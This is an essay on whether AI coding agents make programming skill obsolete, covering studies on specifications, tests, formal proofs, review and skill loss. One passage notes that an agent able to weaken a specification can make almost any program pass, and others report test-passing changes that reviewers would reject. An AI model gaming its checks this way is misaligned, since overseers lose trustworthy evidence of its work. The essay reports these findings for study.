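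These models date from 2024 and 2025. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because someone had already written down every answer. Real users often can't say which file is at fault. *Asking What Matters* (2026), an analysis of 700 underspecified programming tasks, finds that a question is useful only if the answer affects whether the task succeeds and the user is able to give it. The shop's employee can say whether couples count as one customer, but probably not whether the program should convert accented characters to a standard form before comparing them.

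In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) used newer models and left the original requests unchanged. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 projects in Python and Java. They compared each request with the developers' discussion and eventual solution to work out which requirements it had left unstated. The requests averaged about 300 words, but still left an average of 4.53 requirements unstated per task. One request, for example, was a complaint that a data-cleaning program removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files. It didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay as it was.

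Three coding agents, each combined with six models, attempted every task twice and could not ask anyone for help. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination solved 49.7%. An AI judge then traced each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. For most combinations, missed requirements were the most common cause:

| Where the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, by combination of agent and model |
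|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

This is the best available evidence for the critics' claim that specifying is the harder part, at least for agents. It probably overstates the problem somewhat. Zhou and colleagues took the developers' solution as the standard, so an agent that made a different but sensible choice could fail the tests. They also assigned each failure to its earliest cause, which biases the count toward requirements because they come first. The study did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

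The details also complicate the idea that a person has to fill the gaps. The agents were best at working out the general intention and scope of a request. They did worse on the structure of the code, naming conventions and the exact meaning of data. Much of that is information about an existing system, which a newcomer or a better agent could often find by reading the code more carefully.

### Specification-driven development

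If the critics are right, programmers who stop writing code should end up writing specifications. Many have started to, in a practice called *specification-driven development*. People and agents first write a document describing what the software should do, and an agent then builds the software from it. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) explains that GitHub's Spec Kit does this in four stages. It expands a prompt into a detailed specification, adds a technical plan, divides the plan into tasks and generates the code one task at a time. Amazon's Kiro follows a similar sequence of requirements, design and tasks.

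The software writer Böckeler distinguishes three levels of commitment to specifications, a scheme that *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) adopts. *Spec-first* teams discard the specification once the agent has written the code, and *spec-anchored* teams keep both up to date. With *spec-as-source*, people edit only the specification and have the code regenerated from it, which is the aim of a tool called Tessl. That would end hand-coding, and programmers would maintain the specification instead, much as the critics predict. But Böckeler observes that results still vary when the specification is precise. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six such tools, likewise concludes that Spec Kit's biggest weakness is its dependence on the agent interpreting the documents well.

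*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all from 2025 or later. The researchers examined 266 active projects more closely and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

In practice, agents draft most of the specifications. People say what they want, then read and correct the draft, though most of the tool users in the interviews read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Developers use the method mainly for new features and skip it for small changes and urgent repairs.

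Specifications have also become more like code than the toolmakers intended. Most toolmakers want a specification to describe what the software should do, not how. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in the active projects contain implementation details, and that three quarters of those name particular functions, files, data structures or similar elements. This looks like Dijkstra's guess coming true, with people who started in plain English working their way back toward something formal. But some interviewees added such details only where they didn't trust the agent or it lacked information, so the need for them may shrink as models improve.

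Specifications also go out of date. If the shop starts allowing cancellations after packing and nobody updates the specification, an agent that reads it a year later may bring back the old rule. A check can show that the code and the specification don't match, but a person still has to decide which is wrong.

The benefits are uncertain. Most interviewees found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, but couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared the method with ordinary prompting reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and couldn't show that the code was better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from giving the agent a document than from making the developer think first. One interviewee reads each draft asking "is that what I want?" A developer who only skims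 the draft, or leaves the review to another agent, misses the chance to think it through.

### Exactness without a human author

The critics are right that software must be exact. The duplicates program will do something with Carla Osei's entry, and what it does matters to her. But nobody has to specify every case in advance, and the specification can be much shorter and easier to read than the code.

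Step 2 requires only that "someone" settle the open cases, so it doesn't follow that a human must supply the exactness. An agent can settle many of these cases from convention, the existing code or the shop's records. If Ben and Carla Osei pay with different cards and order under their own names, an agent could reasonably infer that they are two customers.

A person is harder to replace when the answer isn't in any record. Suppose the shop offers one voucher per customer and the owner has never considered whether a couple should get one or two. More code and better models won't reveal a decision the owner hasn't made. An AI might be able to make it for the owner, but as long as the owner wants to decide, a person or an AI has to notice the gap and ask.

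The owner can answer without programming skill. But noticing the gap used to take a programmer, and the agents in the two experiments were weak at it. They rarely asked questions on their own and often missed requirements that nobody had stated. The argument from specification therefore supports a need for programming skill for as long as people are better than agents at finding the cases that a request leaves open.

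## Checking generated code

After someone has found and settled the cases that a request leaves open, programmers still need to check that the agent's program does what was decided. They can run the program on examples, read it, or prove that it meets its specification. AI can now help with all three.

### One function, three checks

The online shop packs its orders in boxes that hold ten items each. Someone asks an agent for a function that works out how many boxes an order needs, and the agent writes:

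```
def boxes_needed(items):
    return items // 10 + 1
```

The sign `//` divides and drops the remainder, so 25 items give 2, and adding 1 provides a box for the five left over. But an order of exactly 20 items also gets three boxes, one of them empty, and every other multiple of ten gets an extra box too. Programmers call this a *boundary error* because it appears only at the edge between two cases.

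**Tests.** A test suite might check that 7 items need one box and 25 items need three. The function passes both tests. It would fail a test with 20 items, but someone has to think of that test. Passing a test shows only that the program works in that case.

**Review.** A colleague who reads the line may remember that multiples of ten leave no remainder, or may follow the reasoning about leftover items and see nothing wrong, so approval shows only that this reader found no fault. Reviewers can also find problems that no test covers, such as a box size that the programmer has typed into five different files.

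**Formal verification.** This is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. It needs a specification that a computer can process. If *n* is the number of items (at least 1) and *b* the number of boxes, the specification could have two conditions:

- 10*b* ≥ *n*, so all the items fit.
- 10(*b* − 1) < *n*, so one box fewer would not be enough.

A reader can check the function by writing *n* as 10*q* + *r*, where the remainder *r* is between 0 and 9. The function returns *q* + 1 boxes, which hold 10*q* + 10 items, so everything fits. One box fewer would hold 10*q* items, which is less than *n* only if *r* is at least 1. The proof therefore fails when *r* is 0, and a verification tool could report *n* = 10 as a counterexample.

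The agent then changes the line to `return (items + 9) // 10`. If *r* is 0, this gives *q* boxes, which are exactly full. If *r* is 1 or more, it gives *q* + 1, and *q* boxes would be too few. Both conditions now hold for every order, including sizes that nobody has tested.

Suppose the specification had contained only the sensible-sounding condition that all the items fit. The original function satisfies it, so the proof would have succeeded even though that function sends out empty boxes. A function that packs every item in its own box would also have passed. Even a proof against the complete specification would certify the wrong program if the warehouse had switched to boxes that hold eight. Each proof would be valid, because a proof shows only that the program meets its specification.

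### Meyer's argument

Bertrand Meyer was one of the first to reply to Welsh that AI makes specification and verification more important. He considers prompting a form of requirements engineering. Meyer wrote about the new assistants on the Communications of the ACM blog in 2022, and again in 2023 after trying to program with ChatGPT. In the 2023 post, *AI Does Not Help Programmers*, he argued that a translation or a marketing brochure can be useful if it is almost right, but a program that buys the shares a customer wanted to sell is useless. Language models, he wrote, produce programs that "look correct but have no guarantee of correctness". He also said that he would have written the 2022 post differently in 2023.

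Meyer's evidence was a single conversation with ChatGPT. He gave it a faulty program for binary search, a standard way to find a value in a sorted list, and asked if it was correct. ChatGPT found the fault and, without being asked, offered a repaired version that contained a new fault. When Meyer pointed this out, it apologized and produced another version. Meyer didn't check that one, arguing that patching one failing case after another is a poor way to reach a correct program. He thought AI would be useful for serious programming only if it set off a "renaissance" of formal specification and verification.

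The experiment is out of date, since an agent would now run the program and find many such faults itself. Meyer's general point still applies, because a model can produce a convincing program that is wrong. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) added a calculation that goes back to Dijkstra. If a system has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability p^N. With p at 99.9%, a system of 1,000 modules has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 modules has less than 1%.

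The calculation applies equally to human programmers, whose modules also contain errors, so it doesn't show that generated code is worse than human code. Large systems also stay useful with many faults, because most faults seldom matter. Still, the calculation shows that a low error rate per module gives little assurance when agents produce a great many modules. Meyer makes an exception for casual programs such as demos, where a few errors do little harm.

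### Changes that pass the tests

Coding agents are usually judged by whether their code passes tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how reliable that standard is. Four maintainers, people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and fall 2025 wrote the changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects, and nearly all the changes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they didn't know which were which.

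The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used this as the baseline, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

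Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters less if people stop reading code, as Welsh expects. As a baseline, maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, and they rejected about a third. They were looking at old code without their usual automatic checks, which may partly explain the rejections, but they rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Many of these rejections were probably judgment calls that another reviewer would have made differently.

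One objection is that the models are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so later models may have fewer code quality problems. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work after a review.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and considered only how its code behaved. The model's changes passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An AI auditor then wrote extra tests for each passing change, looking for an input on which it behaved differently from the developers' own fix. After this check, the share of tasks with a passing change fell to 58.2%. The paper describes the drop as about a quarter of the passing changes, but 26.8 points out of 85 is nearly a third. Some of the rejected changes may have been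 acceptable alternatives to the developers' fix, and stronger models have come out since. Still, newer models evidently don't solve the problem just by passing more tests.

### Automatically generated tests

AI-written tests may also help, since in the audit they exposed differences that the projects' own tests had missed. Generating more of them takes little effort. The first version of the box function is wrong for one order size in ten, so 50 random sizes would include at least one bad case with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Random tests are much less likely to catch a fault that affects one input in a billion.

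A test also needs a correct result to compare with, and this is harder to generate than an input. Ma and colleagues' auditor had the developers' fix to compare with. For the box function, a computer can check any answer against the two conditions in the specification, so nobody has to work out the number of boxes by hand. If there is no specification or earlier program, an agent has to take the expected results from its own reading of the request. De Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that tests that share the code's wrong assumptions find nothing. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that each box holds ten items, its tests will make the same assumption and miss the error, however many it writes.

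Tests can also be too strict, which was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change.

### What happens to agents' code in real projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on more than 700 public code bases. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records who wrote which lines. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and people deleted most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the data. Better agents may explain the increase, but the newer data also covers more than three times as many code bases and a different mix of agents. Both figures are probably too high, because the data leaves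 out sessions whose results the developer abandoned entirely.

Developers did much of their checking during the conversation. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

Code that survives isn't necessarily good. When an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept more of what it produced, 65%, but a security scanner also raised far more warnings:

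| Who wrote the committed code | New security warnings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.12 |
| Humans and agents together | 0.15 |
| Agents, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues call the sessions in the last row "vibe coding", but they counted lines of code and couldn't tell whether anyone had read them. Less careful checking might explain the higher rate. The choice of project might also explain it, if people hand whole programs to agents mainly for the kinds of software where such warnings are common.

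The faults behind these warnings are also the easiest for a machine to remove. The scanner found them by matching the code against known risky patterns, so a team could run it before every commit and have the agent fix what it finds. The scanner wouldn't detect a double refund, because that is a fault only under the shop's rules.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to code after a merge, using 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, about 91,000 by five coding agents and 21,000 by people. Projects merged pull requests from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex more often than human ones, and merged those from GitHub Copilot and Devin less often. But a merge is weak evidence that anyone checked the code. Half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within 30 seconds of opening, although the developer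 may already have read the code in a chat window.

The researchers then took 1,560 merged commits from each agent and from the human group and checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact. The agents' share was slightly lower at all three points. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random agent commit survived better than a random human one, minus the chance that it survived worse. It was between −0.05 and −0.14, where 0 means no difference. The study didn't separate repairs from rewrites made because plans had changed. The results are therefore only slight evidence that agents' code was worse in mid-2025, and they are a poor guide to current agents.

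### Why a second AI reviewer helps less than it seems

People can't read everything that agents write, so some teams have another AI review it. Current models can be very good at catching faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they also rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A reviewer that rejected everything would never miss a fault, so a low miss rate is valuable only if false alarms are also rare.

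Adding a reviewer should catch some of what the other one missed. How much depends on whether they miss the same things. For reviewers A and B,

P(both miss a fault) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A did)

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If B misses 60% of the faults that A misses, together they miss 12%. If B misses every fault that A misses, together they miss 20%, the same as A alone.

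Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. The researchers also used some models' answers to grade other models. A grader gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

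These were general-knowledge questions, and agreeing on a wrong answer isn't the same as overlooking the same bug. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly, using 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had generated, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song ran the study alone, and the records of Claude's reviews are incomplete.

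Using different models to review code can't correct a mistake that comes from missing information. If neither model has been told that the warehouse's boxes now hold eight items, both will approve a function that divides by ten, and adding more models won't help. Someone who has seen the boxes would notice the error at once.

### Cheap proofs

A proof checker is a comparatively small program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules, so it doesn't share the blind spots of language models. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Until recently, few projects used formal verification, which means proving that code is correct, because it took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof,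 or about half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. An AI is well suited to the work because the checker rejects its failed attempts and it can try again.

De Moura, the chief architect of the proof language Lean, reports that in early 2026 Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. It also proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Claude did both with little human guidance. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The converted library also passed zlib's existing tests, which were needed as evidence that it did the same job.

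The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs from the code and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the application code, but it crashed the program with a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as several exabytes. The fault was in the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The agent also found a serious memory error in Lean's own runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

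Three benchmarks measure how well AI can write proofs about software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether models can write programs with proofs from formal specifications, in three verification languages. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on whole code bases, where changing one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can prove properties of the designs of real systems.

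| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025 | Individual programs with proofs | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Whole code bases with proofs, in Lean | 27 of 43 fully solved by the best agent |
| *TLAPS-Bench*, November 2026 | Proofs about system designs | 31 of 70 by GPT-6.1 Sol |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but agents can now prove a good deal of software correct when given a specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma and colleagues tested agents with and without a specification. Agents given a correct formal specification fixed 95.1% of the problems, compared with 85.0% without one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%. Agents that had to write their own specification did no better than agents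 without one.

Only 56% of the specifications that agents wrote passed an audit by other AIs. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behavior, like the one for the box function, which required only that all the items fit. The correct specifications came from an AI that had already seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests, neither of which is available for a new feature. The proofs also applied to a translation of the code into a verification language, so the researchers needed further checks to show that the Python version did the same thing.

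### What a specification makes automatic

Once a program has a correct and precise specification, machines can do most of the work of checking its behavior. They can generate inputs, test the results against the specification, search for counterexamples and check proofs. If an agent can't find a proof, random tests against the same specification still give some assurance. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified software without human review of the code. The researchers protected the specifications because an agent that can weaken a specification can make almost any program pass.

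Machines can also find some errors in a specification. Ma and colleagues tried to prove that the old, faulty code met each new specification. If the proof succeeded, the specification was too weak. They also made small changes to the correct code to see whether the specification would rule out the altered versions. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could satisfy a given specification, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. De Moura suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by using a slow, simple program as the specification and having the AI prove that a faster one gives the same results.

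Proofs can still miss faults. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software together with proofs, but only tests with known answers, trial connections to other programs and human review of the specifications caught some of the faults. It is also hard to state formally that code should be easy to change, which METR's maintainers cared about.

A proof also can't show that the specification is what people want. The warehouse manager can confirm that a box holds ten items without reading any code. It is harder to notice that a specification doesn't rule out empty boxes, because every condition in it is true and the proof succeeds.

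## What a supervisor has to understand

A supervisor can't notice that a specification allows empty boxes without knowing how the warehouse packs orders and how the program represents this. People who argue that humans will only supervise assume that such directing and checking isn't programming. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would have disagreed, because he thought this kind of understanding was the main thing programmers produce.

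### Naur's theory of a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) takes its sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why that part is the way it is, and how to fit in a change. In the online shop, the programmer who wrote the cancel function knows that packed orders can't be cancelled because the warehouse staff don't want to unpack boxes. When the shop starts selling gift cards, this programmer can judge whether to treat them as another way to pay or handle them separately.

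Naur's main example was a compiler that one group of programmers had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several of its major proposals, the second group ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

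Naur thought better documents wouldn't have solved the problem. To fit a change into a program, someone has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur argued that rules can't define this resemblance, just as they can't define what makes two faces alike. He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He called rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem again. He said newcomers to a living program should work alongside the people who understand it, as students learn a musical instrument under a teacher.

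"Strictly impossible" is too strong for the evidence, which consists of two cases that Naur knew firsthand or from people involved. But the compiler case shows that a change can work correctly and still make a program worse, and that people who had the documents couldn't see this.

### Programs that no human built

By Naur's definition, a program that an agent wrote may be dead on the day it goes into service. When an agent restricted the shop's cancel function to paid orders, for example, its reason was in the text of that session. Unless someone saves that text, an agent that opens the file six months later will see the restriction but not the reason for it.

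But some of Naur's argument doesn't apply to agents. He argued that rules can't define resemblance, but developers train language models on examples of it instead of giving them rules. His argument doesn't rule out that such a model could detect how a gift card resembles a bank card. His advice to discard old code and start again is also much easier to follow when new code takes little work to write.

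An agent can recover much of a program's theory by reading the code and running it, but not the reasons that nobody wrote down. The six lines of the cancel function, for example, contain nothing about unpacking boxes. A person who directs agents for years could keep this part of the theory, which connects the program to the shop, and leave the rest to the agents. This works only as long as the agents can handle whatever goes wrong inside the code.

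### Bainbridge's operators

Factories had a similar problem decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to operators when a computer starts running an industrial plant. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time the system fails. Taking over then requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Classroom training can't easily replace the lost practice, since people remember little of what they are taught but never apply. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

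Monitoring is also difficult in itself, because even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need time to take in the state of the plant, and those who ran one by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to do so.

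Software is more forgiving in some ways, since a pull request can wait while the reviewer thinks, and a team can often restore the previous version if a new one fails. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53. In *What We Lose When Coding Becomes Reviewing*, Arthur quotes Anthropic's term for this problem, the "paradox of supervision," which is that people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it too much.

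### An experiment on learning with AI

Bainbridge's later operators correspond to people who learn to program with AI from the start. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn this way. They recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years. They had 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

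According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors helped them learn.

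Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
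| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find faults and check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows did about as well as those without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the ones who asked questions may have been more interested in Trio or quicker to learn it. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people. More surprisingly, the nine people who pasted the assistant's code scored about the same as the nine who retyped it by hand, so typing out code you didn't work out yourself evidently teaches little.

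In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but points out that they may also do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would break even by doing a third more of them. The two minutes the AI group saved wouldn't have been enough for that. Current agents save far more time than a GPT-4o chat window did, but Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because agents require less of them. Goedecke also notes that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so avoiding AI to learn more can make them worse at their jobs.

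### What later studies found

Later experiments mostly had similar results. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and with better results, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When all the students had to extend their sites without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

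The students also took a quiz on web programming beforehand. Among those with the agent, quiz scores predicted who would understand their site but not who would build a good one. A manager who looked only at the finished sites couldn't have told which students could supervise the agent. Students who accepted its changes one file at a time understood more than those who let everything through, although they also knew more to begin with. Even they understood less, on average, than the chatbot's users.

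The loss may last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of their code at a later test, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. Recall suggests how closely the students had looked at their code, though remembering a line is not the same as understanding a program.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) has the most encouraging results. Its 35 participants each wrote one small Java function by hand and one with a chat model, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both functions and in a third they hadn't seen before.

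| Code | Planted errors found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood their own code best, as Naur would expect. But the AI saved them about ten minutes of writing, and the search took only half a minute longer, so on these figures using it seems worthwhile. The functions were small and only minutes old, though, and some participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another small study they cite, developers who checked the AI's work frequently understood the code better.

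### The effort of supervising agents

Working with a single agent can take very little effort. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." The work becomes tiring when the agent gets stuck. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described pasting in an error message, getting new code that also failed, and repeating the process without understanding the problem any better.

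Running several agents at once is more demanding than running one. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, found it surprisingly effective but mentally exhausting. One possible reason is that a developer who returns to an agent after looking at three others has to work out again what it was doing and why, without the quiet half hour before a shift that Bainbridge's operators had.

The work can also isolate people. Fortune (2026) quotes Fung, an engineering head at Anthropic, saying that work on the Claude Code team "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone was busy with their own agents. The company introduced hackathons and lunches where employees program in pairs, and Fung learned something each time from watching a colleague work. Naur thought that a program's theory passes from one person to another through this kind of contact.

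### The case for leaving code unread

Programmers have long relied on code they don't understand. They trust compilers, which offer guarantees that language models don't, and they use libraries they have never opened. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a commentary on Naur, explains that a programmer who isn't maintaining a library doesn't need a mental model of how it works inside. If agents maintain the shop's software, its developers may likewise need to know only what each part is supposed to do. The comparison is weaker for code that only one company runs. A popular library has maintainers who understand it and thousands of users who may find a fault first, while a fault in the shop's cancel function will show up only at the shop.

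Agents can also help people understand code when they need to. A developer who has never read the refund code can ask an agent to explain it, trace what happens to one order, or try cancelling the same order a hundred times. Naur's second group would have benefited from an adviser that had read all the documentation and was always available. The explanation may be wrong, but the developer can check much of it by running the program. It's harder to know which questions to ask, because someone who has never thought about two cancellations arriving at once won't ask the agent to test that case.

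Experienced developers add that reading was never the best way to check a program. Willison (2026) describes the key skill as giving agents confident instructions and then confidently verifying the result, which only sometimes means reviewing every line. According to nocode.tech's *The Line Between Vibe Coding and Real Engineering Is Disappearing*, the code that Willison no longer reads in full includes routine pieces that come with tests and documentation. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but Willison draws on 25 years of experience to decide which pieces are routine, so the approach also relies on skills that came from doing the work by hand.

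Evidence from people without that experience would therefore be more informative. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The software consultancy Thoughtworks summarizes the analysis as finding that lawyers, managers and accountants succeeded at technical work at rates within a few percentage points of software engineers'. That counts against the view that only programmers can direct agents. However, people choose their own tasks, and an accountant who automates a monthly report is probably attempting something easier than an engineer who changes a payment system. The accountant also knows what the report should contain. And as the tic-tac-toe experiment showed, people can get a good result from an agent without understanding it well.

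### Learning to supervise without writing code

Directing and checking an agent takes little programming skill when the program is small and the user can judge its results directly, as the accountant can with the monthly report. But the supervisor of software that many people depend on for years has to choose what to test, recognize a change that works but doesn't fit the rest of the software, and find the cause of a failure when the agents can't. These tasks use programming skill, even if the supervisor never types a line of code. For such software, the premise that directing and checking are not programming is false, at least while agents still need this help.

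People can probably acquire much of that ability with little hand-coding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, retyping code didn't help, while some people who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions did very well. Naur compares the learning to that of a musical instrument, where students must do "the relevant things" under guidance. For a supervisor, these are specifying, predicting what a program will do, and tracking down faults. Accepting an agent's work provides none of this practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes the same distinction after following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Two people can produce identical work with AI but end up with different skills if one uses it to support practice and the other to avoid it. Yao's evidence suggests that qualifying rounds for contests that ban AI tend to admit users who practise this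 way and exclude those who avoid practice.

None of the experiments followed beginners for the years it takes to become an expert, so they can't show whether someone who has never written a program could learn to supervise a large one. Deliberate practice would be the obvious way to teach beginners to supervise. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator, and Goedecke thinks engineers may have to spend 20% of their time studying their own code. Such practice would be more necessary if agents were more reliable, because supervisors would see fewer failures to learn from in their ordinary work.

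## Whether deciding and checking can be automated too

Supervisors need programming skill only as long as agents need people to find gaps in specifications and faults that tests miss. Agents are weak at this today, but three years ago they were weak at fixing bugs too. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that people will still do the deciding and checking even if AI becomes far more capable.

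### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding, which includes framing the problem, specifying the software and planning. The filling is executing, meaning design and implementation. The bottom layer is delivering, which covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. A team moves back and forth between the layers, and all three require a deep understanding of the code and the business.

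They think AI has made writing code much faster but left deciding and checking mostly unchanged. They argue that writing code was never the main constraint, citing a 2019 paper that collected earlier studies and found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time on it. They conclude that even instant, perfect execution would now change little.

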